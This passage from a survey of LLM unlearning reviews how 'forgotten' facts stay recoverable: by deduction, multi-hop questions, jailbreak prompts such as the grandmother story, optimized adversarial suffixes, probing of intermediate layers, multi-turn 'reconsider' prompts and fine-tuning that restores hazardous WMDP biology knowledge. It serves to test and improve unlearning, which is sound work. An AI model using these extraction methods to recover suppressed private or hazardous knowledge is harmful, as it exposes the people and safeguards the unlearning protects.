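Wu and colleagues built a dataset of 100 fictitious people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models on it, then tried to make each model forget 55 family facts, one at a time. They used gradient ascent, NPO, a version of the Harry Potter method, and task vectors. The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the target until it overfits, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model.

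The table gives average results for the two larger models. Accuracy is measured once recall has reached 0.8, and recall is measured while accuracy is still at least 0.8.

| Method | Accuracy, Llama 2 7B | Accuracy, Llama 3 8B | Recall, Llama 2 7B | Recall, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Task vectors | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

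No method reached 0.8 on both scores in any model. Even at the best accuracy in the table, 0.77, the model lost roughly 160 of about 700 other facts to forget one. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage, so the difficulty is in also blocking the deductions, which can require removing more than ten facts. Most of the damage was to facts closely related to the target. In the larger models, gradient ascent preserved over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

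These results probably understate how hard deep unlearning is in this family, since a recall of 0.8 still leaves the target deducible. But facts about families imply one another unusually often, and far fewer facts would imply a novelist's favorite food. Wu and colleagues chose an invented family partly because existing databases of real facts were too incomplete. Some listed country A as a neighbor of country B but not B as a neighbor of A.

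### Real facts and partial evidence

Strict rules miss many ordinary inferences. For example, someone who chairs a company's meetings and signs its executive decisions may well be its chief executive, but no rule guarantees it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu et al., 2025) therefore uses a judge instead of the rules, and replaces the invented family with facts from YAGO3-10, a database built largely from Wikipedia.

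For each of two models with seven or eight billion weights, they chose 200 facts that the model had learned as targets for unlearning. They asked the model to answer "Yes", "No" or "Unknown" about related facts, up to three steps from the target's subject. They passed the facts that the model affirmed with enough confidence to another language model, o4-mini, which rated from 0 to 5 how strongly those facts supported the target, without using outside knowledge. An unlearning method that lowered the rating from 5 to 3 scored 0.4.

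In most of the experiments, counting related facts as well as the target lowered the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20%. In more than half, the reduction exceeded 30%. Some of the largest percentage drops mean little because the method had barely worked even on the target alone. For example, the score of one training method that used random labels fell 74%, from 0.027 to 0.007. NPO's drop from 0.389 to 0.244 on the Qwen model is more informative.

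The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on a sample of 50 targets. But the judge may overstate how easily an attacker could deduce a fact, because it is given the conclusion to look for. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, unlearning had lowered the model's confidence that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. The judge could still infer this from two other facts: the firm is known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties, and that company owns Brookfield Place. These facts are a reasonable hint for someone who already suspects the answer, but someone who doesn't could draw several other conclusions from them. Confirming a suspicion can still do harm, especially when the secret concerns a person.

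Wei and colleagues also found no method that consistently combined strong forgetting with little damage to other knowledge. In one Llama experiment, for example, SCRUB scored 0.959 for forgetting the target facts and 0.658 when related facts were included, but only 14.5% of the model's answers about unrelated facts in the target's neighborhood stayed the same.

### Questions that use the forgotten fact

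The forward test is closer to how people use a chatbot. A user might ask for the birthplace of Tesla's chief executive without naming Elon Musk. The question has two "hops", from Tesla to Musk and from Musk to Pretoria, and a model that has forgotten who runs Tesla should have trouble answering it.

In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) made models forget single facts and then asked two- to four-hop questions that depended on those facts. The table shows how often the model ranked the correct answer first, before and after NPO with additional training on a retain set.

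| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B before | After | Phi-3.5 Mini before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forgotten facts | 99.2% | 66.8% | 89.1% | 36.6% |
| Multi-hop, using a forgotten fact | 98.1% | 90.0% | 81.4% | 88.5% |
| Multi-hop, using only retained facts | 98.3% | 95.4% | 81.5% | 90.2% |

The Llama model retained two thirds of the "forgotten" facts, so its success on the multi-hop questions is only mildly surprising. The Phi result is much more surprising because the model lost most of the single facts but got better at the multi-hop questions that depended on them. Its score on those questions ended up within two points of its score on multi-hop questions that needed no forgotten facts.

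This looks like suppression of particular questions and answers, but the model may instead have been trained on text about "the Pretoria-born head of Tesla" and be able to answer without using the forgotten fact. Phi's written answers also became less accurate on both sets of multi-hop questions, so the ranking test is a better measure of what the model could still pick out than of what a user would see.

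Longer chains are only one way to reach a fact indirectly. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 15 unlearning methods on four kinds of variation. In an earlier version of the study, Wang, Jing and colleagues illustrated them with the fact that Prince Charles's son is Prince William:

- a rephrased question, such as "Which person is Prince Charles's son?"
- another name for the subject, as in "Who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George?"
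- the reversed relation, "Who is the father of Prince William?"
- one further step of reasoning, "When is Prince Charles' son's birthday?"

The methods tended to make models forget the answer to the exact question but keep related material, including paraphrases of the answer. Wang, Jing and colleagues propose PERMU, which adds noise to the words that the answer depends on most, such as the name "Prince Charles". With the name scrambled, the model's predictions rely more on grammar than on facts. PERMU compares these predictions with the normal ones and trains the model not to predict the words that the name had made likely. They report that, at best, PERMU improved forgetting of the target by 50.40% and of the related material by 40.73%. Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *The Unlearning Mirage*, that using other names or asking multi-hop questions can recover facts that a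 model seemed to have forgotten.

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, built a similar test from chains of up to three facts in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia's fact boxes. They trained the models only on direct questions and kept all the other kinds for the test. These are forgetting scores for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, where 1 is complete forgetting:

| Method | Direct | Paraphrased | Reversed | Multi-hop |
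|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.112 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.235 | 0.279 | 0.236 | 0.155 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.209 | 0.406 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 |

Unlearning with NPO carried over fairly well to paraphrases but hardly at all to reversed questions. NEDS, the method that Dahal and colleagues propose, combines NPO with training that preserves up to ten facts related to the target. Its perfect multi-hop score is impressive, but it is difficult to tell how much other knowledge the model lost. On a separate score for retained knowledge, NEDS got 0.698, the original model 0.728 and NPO 0.938. This score isn't a very good guide to damage, since unlearning with NPO apparently raised it far above the original model's.

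### Six forms of reasoning

Most multi-hop tests use simple chains. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, wrote questions in six logical forms, using Wikidata facts and the Harry Potter books. They call unlearning leak-resistant if the knowledge stays inaccessible through all of these forms (path consistency) and also survives attempts to recover it. Their forgetting score is the percentage of the original model's accuracy that disappears, so a model that drops from 80% to 20% scores 75. These are the scores for two methods on Llama 3.1 8B:

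| What the question requires | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 71.9 | 22.0 |
| Following a chain of facts | 60.6 | 33.0 |
| Applying a general rule to a case | 63.0 | 6.8 |
| Recognizing another name for the subject | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Combining several conditions | 44.3 | 87.9 |
| Eliminating the alternatives | 31.4 | 81.3 |
| Reasoning back from a false consequence | 26.8 | 10.6 |

NPO looks much better when tested with direct questions and chains than with the last two forms. But indirect questions don't always reveal more. RMU hid the answer far better when the model had to combine conditions or eliminate alternatives than when it was simply asked for the fact. Judging a method by any single form of reasoning is therefore risky.

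Some forms are probably also easier to guess. Asking which continent someone's country is in leaves only a few possible answers, and an elimination question leaves even fewer. If a model that never knew the facts would get 40% of such questions right, and the original model gets 80%, even perfect forgetting would score only 50.

In the recovery half of the benchmark, Qian and colleagues tried to recover answers to questions that a model had stopped answering correctly. They sampled answers at random, repeated key words in the prompt, or stored the model's weights at lower precision. The models remained highly vulnerable to these attacks, and answers to multi-hop questions were often easier to recover than answers to direct ones.

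### Searching for paths and cutting them

If related facts can restore the target, a developer could remove some of them too. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents DUMIC, a method for choosing which ones. DUMIC works with existing unlearning methods, such as NPO, and changes only which facts they remove.

DUMIC first prompts the model for facts about the target's subject, then for facts about the people and things in those answers, and so on until it reaches the target's object. It also searches the model's intermediate layers for names that never appear in the written answers. Another language model then checks whether each resulting path of facts supports the target, and DUMIC discards paths that contain facts the original model lacks.

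The last step is a minimum cut, a standard calculation that finds the cheapest set of links whose removal breaks every path between two points. DUMIC sets the price of each fact at the model's confidence in it. Suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, and the model has the following confidence in four supporting facts (the numbers are invented):

| Path | Fact about Ron | Fact about Ginny |
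|---|---|---|
| Through Arthur | Arthur is his father: 0.9 | Arthur is her father: 0.8 |
| Through Molly | Molly is his mother: 0.9 | Molly is her mother: 0.6 |

The cut must include one fact from each row, and the lowest possible total is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. DUMIC would therefore make the model forget both of Ginny's parents and keep Ron's.

Wang, Niu and colleagues tested this on 100 Harry Potter facts per model, choosing those with the most supporting paths. The first score in the table measures how far unlearning weakened these paths, and the second is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same. Both scores are for NPO with additional training on a retain set.

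| What the model had to forget | Qwen3.5-27B: paths weakened | Nearby answers unchanged | Gemma4-31B: paths weakened | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The targets alone | 0.555 | 94.8% | 0.387 | 92.6% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.947 | 61.3% | 0.999 | 19.6% |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.883 | 89.1% | 0.583 | 84.4% |

The cut seems a good tradeoff on Qwen, where it weakened the paths almost as much as removing all the supporting facts and did much less damage. On Gemma, it worked better than forgetting the targets alone but left much of the supporting structure usable. Removing all the supporting facts from Gemma with plain gradient ascent changed every nearby answer and reduced the model's score on a reasoning test to zero. With the cut, the reasoning score was 0.698, compared with 0.814 for the untouched model.

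These figures leave out some of the damage because the nearby facts in the test exclude the supporting facts. Forgetting who Ginny's parents are, for example, wouldn't count. The method also works less well as the list of targets grows. Averaged over five unlearning methods on Qwen, the path score fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200, perhaps partly because the search found fewer of the paths to the later targets.

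DUMIC also has the weaknesses of the methods it relies on. If NPO only suppresses the answer to a question about Ginny's father, anyone who can get around the suppression can still follow the path.

### How far forgetting should spread

Deep unlearning requires more than making a model act as if it had never learned the target fact. Someone who has never heard of Wyatt, but learns that his father is Camila's husband, will probably conclude that he is Camila's son. A model retrained without the one sentence about Camila's child could make the same deduction. If the goal is to match that retrained model, being able to deduce the fact is not a failure.

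Defenders of deep unlearning can reply that they have a different goal, which is to prevent people from obtaining the fact. A patient who wants a diagnosis forgotten is still exposed if the model can deduce it. This argument is persuasive when the premises are as private as the target, but much less so when they are public, because an attacker can look them up and either give them to the model in a prompt or deduce the fact using common sense.

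The loss of other knowledge is a more serious objection. Choi and colleagues concede that people may disagree about how many hops a model should forget, since following every connection could erase a great deal of knowledge. Much of that knowledge matters to other people. If Camila asks a company to forget the child, one minimal set removes the record of Xavier's marriage, which Xavier may not have requested. A minimum cut reduces the number of such losses but doesn't select them by importance. DUMIC favors removing the facts the model is least sure of, and an obscure fact can matter much more to someone than a famous one.

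Dahal and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach to related facts. NEDS trains the model to keep the target's neighboring facts, because forgetting a person's birth date shouldn't erase their profession. That is sensible for most neighbors, but some may be premises that deep unlearning would have to remove. *DUET* (2026), which presents another unlearning method, says it is a significant challenge to draw the boundary between what to forget and what to keep.

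Whether a fact counts as deducible also depends on the choice of rules. The rule in the Camila example fails for stepchildren. One of Wu and colleagues' printed rules would even count a son-in-law as a child, though this may be a slip. The rule that a parliament sits in the capital works for Canada but fails for the Netherlands, whose parliament meets in The Hague although the capital is Amsterdam.

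Looser inferences raise the same problem. In Wu and colleagues' dataset, children take their father's surname and usually share a parent's birthplace. A model that had forgotten who Wyatt Ross's father is could still give a good clue to the answer by stating where Wyatt and Xavier Ross were born. None of the 48 rules uses surnames or birthplaces, so a model could pass Wu and colleagues' test and still fall well short of Deeb and Roger's standard of zero information. Wei and colleagues use a judge instead of rules, which captures more of these clues, but someone still has to write the judge's instructions and decide how much support for a forgotten fact is too much.

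Deduction is still worth accounting for, even though doing so requires a policy. A developer can choose the rules to suit the request and decide which premises to protect before choosing which others to remove. A clinic's assistant that has to forget a patient's HIV diagnosis should probably forget the patient's prescriptions too, but it should still know what the drugs treat.

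## Attempts to draw out forgotten knowledge by prompting

Someone who wants a forgotten fact can reword the question, dispute the model's answer or talk to the model for a while before asking. Many researchers therefore treat resistance to elicitation as a separate criterion for unlearning.

### How many guesses an attacker gets

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, allow the attacker a fixed number of guesses, $B$. The attacker runs any procedure on the model and comes away with $B$ candidate answers. Sampling the same question many times is one such procedure. The model has deleted the fact only if the right answer is not among the candidates. For $N$ facts with right answers $y_i$ and candidate sets $C_i$, the attack's success rate is

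$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\,y_i \in C_i\,], \qquad |C_i| = B,$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Testing only a single guess would be too lenient, because an attacker can often check several, for example by trying passwords on an account. Some attackers don't need to know which candidate is right, since someone with ten possible email addresses for a person can send harassment to all ten. The tester may also be the person who asked for the deletion, and they won't be satisfied if a list of ten phone numbers reliably includes their own.

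Whether a fact counts as deleted can depend on $B$, the number of candidate answers the attack is allowed. Suppose an attack on a model that is meant to have forgotten Canada's capital returns Toronto, Montreal, Vancouver, Ottawa and Calgary, in that order. The fact counts as deleted at $B = 3$ but not at $B = 4$. At $B = 20$ the attack would probably succeed even against a model that had never learned the capital, since Canada has few large cities. By contrast, twenty random guesses at a ten-digit phone number would include the right one about once in 500 million attempts, so a hit would be very strong evidence that the model had kept the number.

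Patil and colleagues edited GPT-J, an open-weight model, to forget 587 facts, one at a time. The edits trained it to answer "dummy", and by the usual measure they worked almost perfectly. One type of attack read candidate answers from the model's intermediate layers. Another used only prompts: a second model reworded the question, and the attacker sampled several answers to each version. The best internal attack recovered 18% of the facts with one candidate answer and 38% with 20. The rewording attack recovered 29% with 20. Allowing more than 20 candidates added little.

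Some of these recoveries were probably luck, since at least one of the answers was a country, Spain.

### The Harry Potter model under attack

Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to replace Harry Potter content with generic text, and invited others to find what was left. In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) tried ten informal prompts on a home computer. Two answers named Harry Potter, though one credited the series to Terry Pratchett and the other to Michael Scott. Two more came close, including one about a video game villain called "Voldemar Grunther". These results were enough to refute the claim of complete erasure, but not to measure how much knowledge was left.

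Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, were more systematic. On ordinary prompts, the unlearned model had a familiarity score of 0.09, which was 77% below the original model's. They then ran eight tests:

| Test | What the researchers did | Result for the unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Other languages | Translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian | Familiarity fell, as it did for the original model |
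| Jailbreak prompts | Told the model it knew everything about Harry Potter, or asked it to help someone remember books their grandmother had read to them | Familiarity rose modestly |
| Added context | Put the first lines of the first book, or a summary of the series, before the prompt | Familiarity rose |
| Fine-tuning | Trained the model on 800 or 8,000 sentences from the books | Familiarity came close to the original model's usual score after 8,000 |
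| Trivia | Asked two-choice and short-answer questions | Near parity with the original model |
| Internal signals | Looked for right answers inside the model | As easy to find as in the original model, on easy questions |
| Simple instruction | Told the original model to act ignorant | The unlearned model's familiarity was still lower |
| Related subjects | Measured familiarity with five other subjects | Familiarity fell in four of them |

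The unlearning carried over to some extent. In every familiarity test, the unlearned model scored below the original model under the same conditions. The translation test is weak evidence, though, because Llama 2 was poor at Spanish and Russian to begin with.

The trivia results are stronger evidence against forgetting. On short-answer questions, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original. Lynch and colleagues suspect that the familiarity score is too favorable to Eldan and Russinovich's method. A high score requires words that are distinctive of the books, and the method trains the model to avoid those words. A two-choice question doesn't require them, since the model only has to answer "A" or "B". Some of the two-choice questions had implausible wrong answers, so a model that didn't know the books could have guessed well, but luck is a much weaker explanation for the short-answer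 results. The method seems to have changed how the model continues a story more than what it knows about the books.

The related subjects were English mythology, the making of the Harry Potter films, *The Lord of the Rings*, *The Wizard of Oz* and *Dungeons & Dragons*, with about 50 prompts for each. The loss of knowledge about the films is arguably part of the target, since a publisher might want that removed too, but the loss of knowledge about English mythology is clearly over-forgetting.

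Tran To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, automated the attack. Their program adds a string of tokens to the end of a prompt and keeps swapping them for others that make a chosen opening more likely, such as "Let's meet a famous wizard! Harry Potter is". It needs access to the weights but doesn't change them. The search stops when another language model finds a reference in the output that is unique to the books and absent from the original question. These are the shares of prompts that produced such a reference, with unlearning by Eldan and Russinovich's method:

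| Model | Original, plain prompts | Unlearned, plain prompts | Unlearned, after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.7% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 69.7% | 15.5% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.6% | 22.7% | 67.3% |

Tran To and Le conclude that unlearning often conceals knowledge without removing it. That is probably right for the larger models, but the percentages are hard to interpret. The unlearned Llama 3.1 model leaked more after the search than the original did on plain prompts, so the search itself must add to the leakage. The table has no results for the search on the original models, or on a model that was never trained on the books. In principle, the search could also find a string that contains a character's name, and the check would miss this because it compares the output only with the original question.

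### Revealing and teaching

A tester can accidentally supply the knowledge that a prompt seems to draw out. Lynch and colleagues tried to keep the answers to their test prompts out of their summaries of the Harry Potter series, but the summaries still named Ron, Hermione, Hogwarts and Voldemort. A model that had never read the books could take "Voldemort" from the summary, use it in a story and appear to know the series.

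In the extreme case, a user supplies the forgotten knowledge in the prompt, and the model uses it as if it had never forgotten. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) named this "ununlearning" in their paper *UnUnlearning*. For example, a user could paste in the rules of Quidditch, including the 150 points for catching the golden snitch, and ask who won a particular match. Any model that can read and add could answer, even if the rules had been perfectly removed from it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that unlearning can't by itself control what a model helps people do, and that developers also need to filter content.

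Ununlearning is a serious problem for a safety team, because an attacker may supply documents in the prompt. But it isn't evidence that the weights kept anything. To tell whether prompts reveal retained knowledge or supply it, a tester needs to give the same prompts to a comparison model that never learned the forget target. Suppose a tester asks in which genre Carmen Montenegro, "who sets her novels during the Spanish Civil War", mainly writes. The unlearned model answers "historical fiction", but almost any model could infer that from the question. If the unlearned model answers 60% of such prompts correctly and the comparison model 55%, the prompts alone can explain most of the correct answers. If the comparison model answers only 5% correctly, the unlearned model has clearly retained something. The two models should also be about equally capable, because a weaker model would infer less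 from the same hints.

Testers rarely have this control for Harry Potter or biology, but they can at least inspect the prompts for hints. Shostack asked the unlearned model to define "mudblood" and mention the most popular use of "the slur", and got a sensible definition. He left this result out of his count because a model that had completely forgotten the books could have worked out the meaning from "blood" and "slur". Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, dropped an automated prompting method from their tests because its prompts often leaked clues or partial answers. Testers can catch obvious hints like these by inspection, but they can't measure how much subtler ones help.

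### Asking the model to think again

Telling a model that its answer is wrong also teaches it something. If a tester reveals each mistake on a four-option question and allows a second guess among the other three options, the expected score from random guessing rises from 25% to

$$\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}\times\tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested this kind of feedback on the WMDP biology questions. In one version, they told the model it was wrong and removed its first choice from the options. In another, they only asked it to reconsider, without indicating whether it had been right. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

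| Method | First answer correct | Correct after reconsidering | Correct among the three remaining options |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 66.9% | 65.5% | 48.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 41.5% | 67.5% |
| NPO | 24.9% | 47.8% | 60.3% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 36.8% |

Chance is 25% in the first two columns of results and 33% in the last. The request to reconsider contains no information about biology, so the higher scores after gradient ascent and NPO are good evidence that these methods suppressed the knowledge. But the effect varied by model. On Zephyr-7B, reconsidering hardly changed NPO's score, but the model still picked the right answer 59% of the time when three options remained. Unlearned models can do better than the original in the last column because the original gets a second try only on questions that were hard for it.

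Models unlearned with RMU stayed near chance throughout. Pan and Wang suspect that this reflects rigidity more than lost knowledge, since the Llama model changed only 17.6% of its wrong answers when told they were wrong. When they made gradient ascent and NPO more aggressive, the models recovered less knowledge but also stopped responding to corrections.

They also simulated longer conversations, in which a user asked several questions, corrected any mistakes and then asked the test question. With Llama, a prior conversation brought back some of the biology knowledge, whatever the conversation's subject or format. With Zephyr, earlier multiple-choice questions restored the most knowledge, even when they were about sociology. A conversation about sociology teaches no biology, so the suppression seems to have depended partly on the test question coming first.

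### The worst result over many prompts

Diamant and colleagues test several kinds of adversarial prompt and report the highest accuracy that any of them achieves. On WMDP biology, RMU and SimNPO left Llama-3-8B with almost the same accuracy on direct questions, 25.0% and 26.1%. The highest accuracy under adversarial prompts was only 28.1% for RMU but 60.1% for SimNPO, not far below the original model's 69.1%.

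RMU looks much more resistant here, but neither unlearned model would be much use to a biologist. Diamant and colleagues also wrote 100 safe questions on neighboring areas of biology. The original model answered all of them correctly, but it answered 26% correctly after RMU and 29% after SimNPO.

On Zephyr-7B, SimNPO's "worst-case" accuracy was 41.4%, lower than its 45.6% on direct questions. The prompts used to find the worst case must therefore have excluded direct questions, which are the simplest attack and should be included.

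### Reasoning that gives the answer away

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a forgotten fact can appear in the reasoning as well as in the answer. In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) added written reasoning to TOFU's questions about invented authors, fine-tuned a reasoning model on the result, and then tried several ways of making the model forget.

In one version, Yoon and colleagues trained the model to finish with "I don't know" but left the reasoning out of the training loss. After the model unlearned two authors, its final answers scored 0.92 for forgetting, where 1 is complete, but its reasoning scored only 0.08. In effect, the model could work out an author's genre in its reasoning and then answer "I don't know". When they instead trained it on reasoning that gradually led to uncertainty, the answers scored 0.68 and the reasoning 0.53.

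The reasoning was compared one step at a time, with each original step matched to the most similar new one. Comparing the whole text can miss retained knowledge when the model puts the same steps in a different order.

Cutting the reasoning short can bring answers back too. Yoon and colleagues forced the model either to skip its reasoning or to replace it with a short remark that it could answer without much thought. One refusal method seemed to have made the model forget completely after four passes through the training data, but the model's answers still overlapped heavily with the correct ones when it couldn't reason normally. Some overlap is expected, since the base model scored 0.40 on this measure before it had learned anything about the authors. But an empty reasoning section contains no facts about them, so it can't have supplied the answers.

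### Agents that use tools

An agent is a model that works in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a database and reading what they return. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen unlearning methods on agents, using details of invented people such as their dates of birth. In each experiment, they put the details in one of four places: the model's weights, its prompt, a searchable collection of text or a database. They tested each method only where it could have an effect. They counted a leak if a detail appeared in the agent's reasoning, tool requests, tool results, retrieved passages or final answer, or in a summary they asked for afterwards.

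When the details were in a database, a filter called StaR reduced the share of final answers that revealed them from 83% to 46% on a Llama 3.1 model. But the details still appeared somewhere in about 86% of cases, the same as without the filter, because the database's replies contained them.

This is a real privacy failure, and the company should delete the record from its database, but it isn't evidence of whether the model forgot. An agent built on a model that was never trained on information about these people would look up the same records. The database supplies the answer, just as the pasted rules of Quidditch do. Only the experiments with details in the weights test whether the model has forgotten them.

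In those experiments, the amount of leakage found depended heavily on where the tester looked. Before any unlearning, the Llama agent revealed 15% of the details in its final answers, and 68% when the summary was included. Yu and colleagues reached a different verdict on four of the six methods tested in this setting when they counted leaks everywhere instead of only in the final answer.

In a separate comparison, none of twenty published methods demonstrably removed the details they targeted in the weights. The best method was different for each of the three base models. Many methods also impaired the agent's performance. On Llama, the agent failed at least half of its tasks after sixteen of the twenty methods, but it already failed about half without treatment.

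An agent can appear to have forgotten information when it has only stopped working properly. The Llama agent trained to say "I don't know" leaked very little, but it also failed 98% of its tasks. When Yu and colleagues gave the underlying model four options for each detail, it chose the right one 95% of the time, compared with 11% for a model trained without data on the people it was meant to forget. The unlearned model had therefore kept the details.

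ECO, a method that garbles a person's name before the model processes it, almost eliminated leaks from the Llama agent in all four settings. But Yu and colleagues specified exactly which people ECO should protect, whereas a deployed system would have to identify them itself. ECO also suppressed disclosure without removing the details from the model's weights.

### What a failed attempt leaves open

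A successful attempt proves that the model retained the knowledge if the prompt didn't supply the answer and a lucky guess is unlikely, whereas failure shows only that those prompts didn't work on that model.

Patil and colleagues found that defending GPT-J against internal attacks did not necessarily protect it against reworded questions. One defense trained the model to make nearly flat predictions in its intermediate layers as well as at the end. It cut the success of the best internal attack from 38% to about 2%, but rewording the question still recovered 28% of the facts. Testing only internal attacks would have made the deletion look almost complete. Another defense, which included reworded questions in the edit, worked against those exact wordings but not against new ones. More aggressive edits made rewording less successful but lowered accuracy on neighboring facts by nearly 28 points.

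FLAT, a refusal method in Yu and colleagues' comparison, is harder to judge. On Llama, the agent revealed none of the forgotten details in full. It also resisted reworded questions and incomplete statements, although the untreated model leaked 70% of the details when completing the statements. The agent completed them with plausible but wrong details, as a model without the knowledge would, but a model that still had the knowledge could do the same. Yu and colleagues therefore claim only that FLAT resisted their attempts, not that it removed the knowledge. They used a fixed list of questions, so an attacker who adapted each question to the previous answer might extract more.

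## Recovery by fine-tuning and other changes to the weights

Changing a model's weights is a stricter test of unlearning than prompting, because the attacker can try to undo the unlearning itself instead of having to find an input that gets around it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU had cut a model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%.

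A model can't learn the answers to hundreds of biology questions from five examples, so this one had almost certainly kept most of those answers. But many relearning tests use far more data that is also much closer to the forget target. When a fact returns in such a test, the model may have kept it all along or learned it again from the fine-tuning data.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

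Deeb and Roger deal with this problem by training the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others. They choose facts that are independent, so that nobody could guess one from the rest, and split them at random into a training group, T, and a validation group, V. The test has three steps:

1. The developer unlearns all the facts, T and V together.
2. An attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on T.
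3. The attacker tests the model on V.

Suppose T includes the year of the first Moon landing and V includes the year the WHO was founded. Learning that the Moon landing was in 1969 doesn't help date the WHO's founding. But if unlearning trained the model to withhold dates in general, fine-tuning it on the dates in T may weaken that tendency for all dates. If the model then reliably picks the right years in V, its weights must still have held them after unlearning.

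The result is a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

The original model gets the same training, to account for any general improvement at multiple-choice questions. Guessing alone scores about 25%, so if the original model scores 80%, perfect removal would give a recovery rate of about 31% rather than zero.

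Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. They used four datasets:

- Years: major events of the twentieth century and when they happened
- MMLU: academic exam questions, grouped into categories that share little information
- WMDP-Deduped: hazardous-knowledge questions, without those that test skills or repeat the same facts
- Random Birthdays: randomly generated names and years of birth

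The model had learned the history, exam and hazardous facts in pretraining. It couldn't have known the birthdays, so the researchers fine-tuned it on them before trying to remove them.

They tested gradient difference, RMU, and training on random wrong answers. They applied unlearning to the facts as plain text but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, since a fact removed from the model should be missing in every format. They considered only models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained material. On the facts from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%.

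On the Years data, accuracy on V was still high after retraining, even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%. The need to protect other knowledge therefore does not fully explain why the methods failed.

Deeb and Roger also built a model that hides facts more selectively, to see whether the test could find them. They taught it the birthdays while allowing only the first half of its layers to change, then ran gradient difference while allowing only the second half to change, so the birthdays had to remain in the first half. They used other people's birthdays as the retain set, so the model had to learn whose birthdays to hide. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the others was 82%. Retraining on T quickly restored accuracy on the hidden birthdays in V to 83%. The case is somewhat artificial, but it is one of the few in which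 the tester knows for certain that the facts are still there.

### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

The ordinary birthday experiment gave very different results from the other three. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, not much better than guessing. It was still high for RMU, so the test could find hidden birthdays.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes to a model, which are easy to reverse. They had only one dataset of facts taught by fine-tuning, so this is tentative. If they are right, an unlearning method could do well on TOFU, where models learn the facts by fine-tuning, and still fail on facts from pretraining.

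The way training data presents a fact also affects unlearning. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned models on the same facts about invented people in different wordings. One version of the data had a single statement that Reid Perry's father is Richard Perry, another had the same fact worded in three ways, and another put it in a paragraph with Richard's birthplace, job and marriage. They then applied two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and task vectors, and measured how much other knowledge each model lost as it forgot.

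Facts were harder to forget when the model had learned them from several paraphrases. Paraphrasing the facts to be kept made unlearning easier, and paraphrasing everything improved it overall. Unlearning worked worst when a paragraph mixed facts to forget with facts to keep. Giving each fact its own sentence helped, as did forgetting whole paragraphs at a time.

Pretraining text is full of mixed paragraphs, which may be part of why facts from pretraining are so hard to remove. But it also states most facts in many different ways, which these results suggest should make them easier to remove. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri studied only fine-tuned models, and they measured how well unlearning suppressed facts, not whether relearning brought them back. Their work doesn't settle why the birthdays behaved differently.

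### What a test can teach by accident

Feng and colleagues argue that many tests of unlearning provide weaker evidence than they seem to. Some tests give the model information that it then repeats, and others let it score well by relying on cues unrelated to the forgotten facts.

One of their targets is the optimized prompt, a string found by automated search like Tran To and Le's. In one published attack, a single 100-token string raised an unlearned model's accuracy to about 55% on almost 1,300 biology questions. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry about $100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500$ bits. Feng and colleagues estimate that encoding the answers would take about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain them. Their estimate is too high because it ignores lucky guesses. A score of 55% on four-option questions needs only about 0.3 bits per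 question, or less than 400 bits in total.

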